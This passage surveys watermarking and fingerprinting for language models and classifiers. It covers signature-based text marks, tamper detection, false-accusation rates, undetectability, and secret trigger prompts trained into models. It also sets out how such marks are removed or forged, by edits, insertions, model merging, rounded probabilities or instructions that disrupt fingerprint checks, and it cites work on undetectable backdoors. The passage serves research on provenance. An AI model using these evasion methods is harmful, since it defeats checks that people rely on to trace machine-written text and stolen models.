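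A forger would have to break either the ordinary signature scheme, by forging a new signature, or the hash, by making a genuine signature verify on a text far from the original.

The hash in the main construction consists of parity checks on the original text's digits and an ordinary hash of the whole text. Given an edited copy, the verifier uses the parity checks to list nearby strings that could be the original, then uses the ordinary hash to identify the right one. It can then count the differences between the original and the copy.

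The sampler watermarks text by generating it in blocks of n bits and hiding the robust signature of each block in the next. In the secret-key version, a pseudorandom code protects the hidden signature from edits. The detector looks for two neighbouring blocks where the second contains a valid signature of the first. It can also require a longer chain, which proves that several blocks came from the same reply in the same order.

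### Assumptions and parameters

Lin and colleagues describe two versions. Both assume secure digital signatures and a collision-resistant hash function, for which nobody can efficiently find two inputs with the same output.

| | Secret detection key | Public detection key |
|---|---|---|
| Further assumption | exact LPN is subexponentially hard | hash functions behave as if perfectly random |
| Edits tolerated | a constant share of digits, below 1/4 | a share that shrinks as blocks grow, with the start of each block unaltered |
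| Entropy needed | a high, constant rate | somewhat more than log λ bits in every short stretch |

No model can meet the entropy condition for the secret-key version as it is written. The condition requires each block of n binary digits to have at least 4√(1/2 − ε)·n bits of min-entropy, where ε is below 1/4. That is more than 2n bits, but n binary digits can have at most n. The formula comes from a lemma by Christ and Gunn that suits codes tolerating almost 50% errors, while the codes used here tolerate less than 25%.

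A direct calculation gives a more achievable condition. Hiding a codeword in text causes an average error rate below 25% if the text has more than about 0.81 bits of entropy per binary digit. Ordinary text still has far less, since a token with 2 bits of entropy and a 17-digit code has only 0.12 bits per digit. Low entropy can make genuine text fail the check, but it doesn't weaken the protection against forgery, which comes from the signature.

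**Example – tolerating changes to 1% of the digits**

If each block has 100,000 binary digits, or about 5,900 tokens, the hash needs about 8,100 bits to identify the original after changes to any 1,000 digits. Known efficient codes need more. The next block has to carry all of these bits, compared with 328 bits in the scheme by Fairoze and colleagues.

The public-key version tolerates far less change. With million-digit blocks and 100-digit stretches, it allows changes to about five stretches out of 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

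Inserting or deleting a word shifts all the later digits in a block, so one insertion per block can erase the mark in either version. Lin and colleagues expect that a version that withstands insertions and deletions is possible. Their paper provides proofs but no implementation. Eight months later, Milis and colleagues wrote that no cryptographic scheme was yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once.

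### Forgeries that remain possible

The definition still allows several misleading uses of a valid mark:

- **Edits within the limit.** In the 1% example, a forger can replace at least 58 tokens in a block. Changing Turing's year of birth takes far fewer.
- **Additions around a genuine passage.** The detector accepts a text if any long enough stretch passes, whatever the forger writes before or after it.
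- **Changes to the last block.** This block carries the signature of the one before it, but no later block signs it. The proof does not guarantee that its text is genuine.
- **A false prompt.** The signatures cover the reply but not the question, so the steak answer would still pass under the question about the pet.

Recovering the original helps with the first problem, because a reader can see that the model wrote 1912. Lin and colleagues give the example of an instructor who recovers the machine-written text behind a student's essay and judges whether the student used AI in a permitted way. But if detection is public, anyone can recover the text, so readers may be able to restore a name that a user removed from a reply before publishing it.

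Bai addresses false prompts by hiding a hash of the prompt in the reply. Later parts of the reply carry hashes of the text before them. If someone changes the prompt or the text, the hashes no longer match, but the watermark is still detectable.

### Statistical marks that reveal tampering

In *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put two statistical marks in every token. The first depends on the previous token, so an edit disturbs it only briefly. The second depends on all the text so far, so an edit disturbs it from that point to the end. If only the first mark is present, the detector reports tampering.

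In tests on two small models, the scheme detected tampering much more often than any single mark did. However, it could miss a change in the last few words, because such a change disturbs very little of the fragile mark. An honest quotation from the middle of a reply would also appear tampered with, because the earlier text is missing. The scheme has no proof of unforgeability.

Milis and colleagues propose a partly public detector. The sampler uses one of two keys at random for each token, and the provider publishes only one key. Genuine text should score about equally under both. A forger who uses the public detector as a guide raises only the public score, and the provider can test whether the gap between the two scores is too large to be chance.

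The strongest forgery method tested passed the watermark check on almost every text, but this second test caught most of the forgeries. It would not catch someone who changes a date in genuine text without using the detector, because the edit affects both scores about equally.

### Who bears the cost of a mistake

Independently written text has a negligible chance of passing the test for a signed mark. With a statistical mark, the owner chooses the false-positive rate by setting a threshold. Milis and colleagues set the rate at one in 1,000 for both the watermark test and the tampering test, so an unmarked text has about a two in 1,000 chance of a false positive on one of them. They chose these rates rather than measuring them in everyday use.

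Even a low rate can produce many false accusations if few people have copied machine-written text.

**Example – 2,000 essays**

Suppose 100 of 2,000 students hand in machine-written essays, and the detector finds half of them because the rest have been paraphrased. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 19 of the 1,900 honest essays, so about 28% of the flagged students are innocent. At a rate of 0.1%, it flags about two honest essays, and about 4% of the flagged students are innocent.

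The harm from wrongly flagging human text as machine-written depends on how the result is used. A developer filtering machine-written pages out of training data loses a few good pages, but a student may face a disciplinary hearing. Fairoze and colleagues note that even the makers of GPTZero, a style-based detector, say its results should not be used to reprimand students.

Even a correct detection may not prove that a student broke the rules. The student might have quoted a website without knowing that a model wrote it, or rewritten a draft that the course allowed them to generate. Neither a statistical mark nor a signature shows who requested the text, unless the provider also gives each user a separate mark. If detection is public, the student can at least repeat the check instead of trusting the provider's answer.

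When someone forges a watermark, the provider can be blamed for text its model did not write. Fairoze and colleagues suggest that a provider could deny responsibility for text without its signature. This defence is weak as long as a few edits can remove the signature, because the provider's model may still have written the text.

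## Why classifiers and language models allow different guarantees

The table shows the strongest result for each property and each kind of system.

| Property and system | What it covers | Strongest result | Assumption | Adversary covered | In deployed schemes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undetectability, classifier | the owner's secret queries | queries look random, for one constructed task (Głuch and colleagues) | the correct labelling is a random one from a known class | suspects too small to learn the task | none reported |
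| Undetectability, LLM | the model's replies | marked and unmarked models look alike, whatever the prompts (Christ, Gunn and Zamir) | one-way functions exist | any efficient user without the key | no; SynthID-Text's proof covers a set number of replies |
| Unremovability, classifier | altered copies of the model | a guaranteed share of triggers still matches (Bansal and colleagues; *IPCert*) | the judge has the suspect's weights | unlimited computing power, but only small weight changes | none reported |
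| Unremovability, LLM | edited copies of a text | the mark survives edits to a constant share of the text (Christ, Golowich and colleagues) | the permuted codes conjecture and enough entropy | unlimited computing power and the detection key, but limited edits | no; SynthID-Text has only test results |
| Uniqueness, classifier | independently trained models | 90 of 100 triggers match by chance about 6 times in 10^78 | 10 classes, and the owner draws the labels at random | honest developers, but not owners who choose triggers to suit a model | none reported |
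| Uniqueness, LLM | independently written texts | any fixed text has a negligible chance of being flagged (Christ, Gunn and Zamir) | the key is random | writers who have learned nothing about the key | partly; SynthID-Text's error rate depends on a threshold |

The last column refers to SynthID-Text because it is the best-documented text scheme in public use. The studies of classifier watermarks describe experiments rather than products. The table leaves out the unremovability theorem by Adi and colleagues because later attacks suggest that real networks don't meet its persistence condition. For text, Lin and colleagues extend uniqueness, under further assumptions, to forgers who have seen watermarked replies.

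Dang, Lai and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Are Watermarks in LLMs Ready for Deployment?* that text watermarks are not ready for practical use, because the ones they tested made models less useful. Google found no significant loss of usefulness in its live trial of SynthID-Text, so the effect seems to depend on the scheme.

### Spare randomness

An LLM uses a random number to sample each token, and numbers that only look random work just as well. The owner can therefore compute them from a key without changing the token probabilities. The entropy of the reply determines how much room there is for a watermark. A reply of 200 tokens with 2 bits of entropy each has 400 bits, so the model could have written about 2^400 other replies with similar probability.

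A deterministic classifier has no random draws for a watermark to replace. If a marked classifier gave the same label as the original on every input, no set of queries could tell them apart, including the queries in the owner's check. The marked classifier therefore has to give a different label on some inputs, and wherever the original label was right, the new one is wrong. A language model faces the same constraint on prompts that fix its output, such as a request for the Gettysburg Address.

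An owner could make a classifier random on purpose, but this would cost accuracy.

**Example – a classifier that draws its labels at random**

If a classifier with reliable probabilities gives a photograph a 90% chance of showing a dog, it will be right 90% of the time by always answering "dog" for such photographs. If it instead draws the label at random from its probabilities, it will be right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82% of the time. Random drawing gives each answer about 0.47 bits of entropy, which a sampling-based watermark could use, but it raises the error rate from 10% to 18%.

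An LLM usually avoids this problem because many different replies are equally good. Images can vary even more. Zhao and colleagues note that nearly all images and audio are highly random, so watermarking schemes for them simply assume enough entropy. Practical text watermarks, by contrast, can rarely carry a message longer than a few bits.

The owner of a classifier instead hides the watermark among the possible inputs. There are more than 10^7,000 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the owner can change the labels of 100 of them with almost no effect on ordinary use.

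Training also involves random choices, which can hide a backdoor. Głuch and colleagues describe one from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that is hidden in the random numbers used to build the classifier. Even someone who has the whole model and its training data can't detect it.

### Who chooses the test

The owner of a classifier chooses the test inputs and can send more if the evidence is weak. With 10 classes and random labels, an independent model matches all 20 of 20 triggers about once in 10^20 cases. A text detector can use only the text it receives. In the earlier green-list example, 200 tokens gave odds of about one in 75,000.

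A classifier's owner checks for the watermark by querying the suspected copy. The queries have to look ordinary, because whoever runs the copy could otherwise recognize the test and change the answers. A language model's watermark is detected in text that has already been written, so the test need not be hidden. Undetectability applies instead to the model's replies, which must be indistinguishable from unwatermarked ones.

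False alarms can also affect many more people with language models than with classifiers. A classifier's owner tests a few suspect models, while a text detector may check the work of millions of people who have never used the language model.

Despite this, the uniqueness proofs are similar. In both cases, the owner makes a secret random choice that the innocent party's model or text doesn't depend on. Both proofs fail if the owner makes that choice after the model or text exists. Zhao and colleagues point out that, with many existing schemes, a dishonest owner could take an image someone else made and construct a key under which it appears to be marked. For some schemes, the owner can rule this out by publishing a commitment to the key in advance, as Adi and colleagues require for trigger sets.

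### What removal requires

Neither kind of watermark survives if the adversary replaces the marked model or text with an independent one. The two cases differ in how much work this replacement takes and how much of that work the adversary can avoid.

To pass the check that Głuch and colleagues define, a thief needs a source of correct answers other than the stolen model, and someone who already has such a source gains little from the theft. Real removal attacks partly avoid this requirement because the stolen model still answers ordinary inputs correctly. Shafieinejad and colleagues used those answers to train a copy without the watermark.

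Someone removing a watermark from text already has a good answer and only needs to find another good one. Harel-Canada and colleagues, in their formal version of the impossibility theorem, treat the good answers as a graph, linked by small changes. A classification question has only one correct label, so its graph has a single point.

### Generating and verifying

Generating means producing a good answer, and verifying means judging an answer someone else produced. When there are few labels, anyone who can generate can also verify, and vice versa. Someone who knows the right label can check a proposed label by comparing the two. If they can only check labels, they can find the right one by trying them all, which takes at most 1,000 attempts for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

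Neither method works for open-ended text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1000 possible texts of 200 tokens, far too many to try. Comparison fails because two good essays on the same subject have few sentences in common.

Głuch and colleagues say their three-way theorem for classifiers does not automatically carry over to text because a prompt can have many good answers. The defence in their proof treats frequent disagreement between two classifiers as a sign of errors, since two different labels for the same input can't both be right. Two language models would disagree on nearly every prompt even if both answered well, so the defence couldn't use disagreement to detect errors.

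The gap between generating and verifying can favour either the watermarker or the attacker. Zhang and colleagues assume that verifying text is easier than generating it, which helps an attacker remove a mark. The encrypted task described earlier has the opposite property, because anyone can compute an encrypted label but only the holder of the secret key can check whether it is correct.

The gap also limits how much help a definition can give the remover. The impossibility theorem assumes the remover can judge the quality of any answer. Someone who stole a classifier and had the same ability could try every label on each query and keep the correct one, so no watermark would survive. Głuch and colleagues therefore give both parties only random labelled examples, and no other access to the correct labels.

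They conjecture that a generative version of their theorem is possible. This version would replace the correct labelling with a measure of how good each answer is for each prompt, and might give the suspect access to that measure.

### Has anyone proved a generative version?

The closest results are about defending models against misleading inputs, not about watermarks. Głuch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare two kinds of defence. In *detection*, the defender raises an alarm whenever the published model would answer badly. In *mitigation*, the defender may also do extra work after seeing the input and give a better answer. They prove that a classification task allows detection exactly when it allows mitigation.

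This equivalence fails for generative tasks. Głuch and Goldwasser construct a task in which every question has a difficulty level, and a valid answer to a question of level k is itself a question of level at least k + √k. Answering questions up to level k requires a number of training examples roughly proportional to k.

**Example – a model that questions itself**

A defender trains a model on a million examples, so the model can answer questions up to about level one million. The attacker starts with an easy question and feeds each answer back as the next question. Each round raises the square root of the level by about 1/2, so the model reaches its limit after about 2,000 rounds. The attacker then encrypts the question that the model can't answer.

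Half of all ordinary questions are also encrypted, so detection fails because the defender can't tell that this one is unusually hard. But a defender who draws fresh examples can extend the model's reach just far enough to answer the question without learning its level. This takes about 1,000 fresh examples, roughly the square root of the original million, ignoring constant factors.

The proof assumes several cryptographic tools, including a form of fully homomorphic encryption.

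A later version of this work, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, adds Struss as an author and revisits the three-way theorem. It shows that every learnable classification task has either a defence or a transferable attack, provided that the stronger party's resources are about the square of its opponent's. Since watermarks are no longer needed as a third option, the three-way theorem gives no reason to expect that any particular task has a watermark.

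The same paper constructs a generative task that has neither a defence nor a transferable attack when the gap in resources is somewhat less than quadratic. This doesn't refute the conjecture, because the original theorem assumes a larger gap and also allows a watermark as an alternative. The paper leaves open whether every learnable generative task has a defence or a transferable attack at a quadratic gap, or at some larger polynomial gap. No one appears to have published a proof of a generative version of the theorem that includes watermarks.

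### Open-weight language models

Without its sampler, an LLM is deterministic, so the same context always gives the same list of next-token probabilities. Users of an open model control the sampler, so the owner has to watermark the model by changing these probabilities. The marked model must then differ from the original on some contexts, just as a marked classifier must differ from the original on some inputs.

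If a detector can recognise the marked model's text, that text must follow a noticeably different distribution from the original model's. Someone with both sets of weights can sample a text and calculate how likely it is under each model, as OpenStamp's detector does, so the watermark can't be fully undetectable to them. This argument doesn't apply to someone who has only the marked weights.

An LLM's watermark loses undetectability when users can download the model, whereas a provider that keeps the same LLM on its own servers can use an undetectable mark. Watermarked text is easy to rewrite with either kind of access, because a text has many good alternatives however it was generated.

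### Language models with secret trigger prompts

An owner can also mark an LLM the way Adi and colleagues mark a classifier, by training it to give chosen replies to secret prompts. Researchers usually call this fingerprinting, although the word can also mean identifying a model by behaviour it already has. In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024) distinguish fingerprints, which are meant to identify a model, from watermarks, which are meant to identify a text.

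The usual setting, as in *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026), resembles the theft of a classifier. The thief may fine-tune or compress the model and may block prompts that look unnatural.

An LLM has an advantage here, because an unusual reply doesn't have to be a wrong one. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, choose each reply as follows:

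1. Generate a natural-looking prompt of 16 tokens.
2. Rank the possible next tokens by probability, and set aside the most likely ones, which together account for 80% of the probability.
3. Choose one of the next three tokens at random and train the model to give it.

The original model gave the chosen tokens an average probability of 1.4%. These replies are uncommon but sensible, so training on them disturbs the model less than training on random replies would. Nasery and colleagues added 24,576 prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, about a hundred times as many as earlier schemes allowed, with little loss of quality.

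Sensible replies may also make the triggers harder to find. Someone who steals a classifier can look for inputs on which its output differs from that of an independent classifier, but the same search reveals little for language models because their replies often differ anyway. A thief who has the original, unmarked model could still notice that a token's probability has risen from about 1% to nearly 100%.

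Uniqueness again comes from a secret random choice. If a token is chosen at random from three candidates, an independent model will match it at most a third of the time on average, whatever probabilities it assigns to them.

**Example – 60 matches out of 100 prompts**

An owner sends 100 secret prompts and requires more than 60 matches. By the bound that Nasery and colleagues prove, the false-alarm rate is at most

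exp(−(2/100) × (60 − 100/3)²) ≈ 7 × 10^-7.

A thief may learn the prompts during the check and block them afterwards. If the owner never uses a prompt twice, 24,576 prompts are enough for 245 checks.

Russinovich and colleagues focus on false claims. They use ten questions and a list of 256 short replies, such as "Sure" and "Absolutely". For each question, a hash of that question, the other nine and the list determines the expected reply. The owner needs only two matches out of ten. The researchers estimate a false-alarm rate of about 4.5 in 100,000, based on tests in which unmarked models gave the expected reply less than once in 1,000 attempts.

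Two matching replies out of ten are enough to claim ownership, but their argument against forgery assumes that an accuser must guess all ten, which has a probability of 1 in 256^10. Suppose an accuser picks ten questions that a model already answers with replies from the list. Each random arrangement of the list then gives at least two matches with a probability of about 1 in 1,500. The accuser can keep rearranging the list and recomputing the hashes without sending the model any more questions. A dated commitment to the questions and the list, made before the model's release, would prevent this.

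None of these studies proves that the trained replies will persist. *FPEdit* (2025) reports no false positives on four models, but when the marked model was merged with an unmarked one, fewer marks survived as the unmarked model's share grew. A thief can also disrupt the check without changing any weights. For example, a standing instruction to begin every reply with "ANSWER:" changes the opening words the owner looks for. Russinovich and colleagues counter this by training the model with many such instructions. Classifiers don't have this problem, because their output format doesn't allow changes in style.

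Some of the contrast between classifiers and language models depends on what the owner wants to identify. An owner who uses trigger prompts to recognise a stolen LLM chooses the test inputs, has to disguise them and worries about changes to the weights, just like the owner of a classifier. Trigger prompts can't show whether the model wrote a suspicious essay, because its ordinary replies carry no mark.

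### Classifiers that return probabilities

Many classifiers return a probability for each label instead of a single answer, which gives the owner another place to put a watermark. Changing a probability from 73.1% to 73.4% on a secret input can leave the top label unchanged, so the watermark need not reduce accuracy.

The closest test of this kind of access is *EverTracer* (2025), which trains a language model to memorise certain texts and later checks whether a suspect model gives them unusually high probabilities. The check needs the probability of each token, which is more than ordinary black-box access provides but less than access to the weights.

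The suspect controls how much of the classifier's output the owner sees. A thief can erase a mark in the last digits of the probabilities by rounding them or returning only the top label, and the classifier stays just as accurate. The owner would then have to rely on wrong labels again.

Returning probabilities also adds no randomness that a watermark could use, since the same photograph still produces the same probabilities. A user who had the original classifier could compare its probabilities with those of the watermarked one and notice the change. Probabilities let the owner measure a classifier more finely, but each photograph still has only one correct label.
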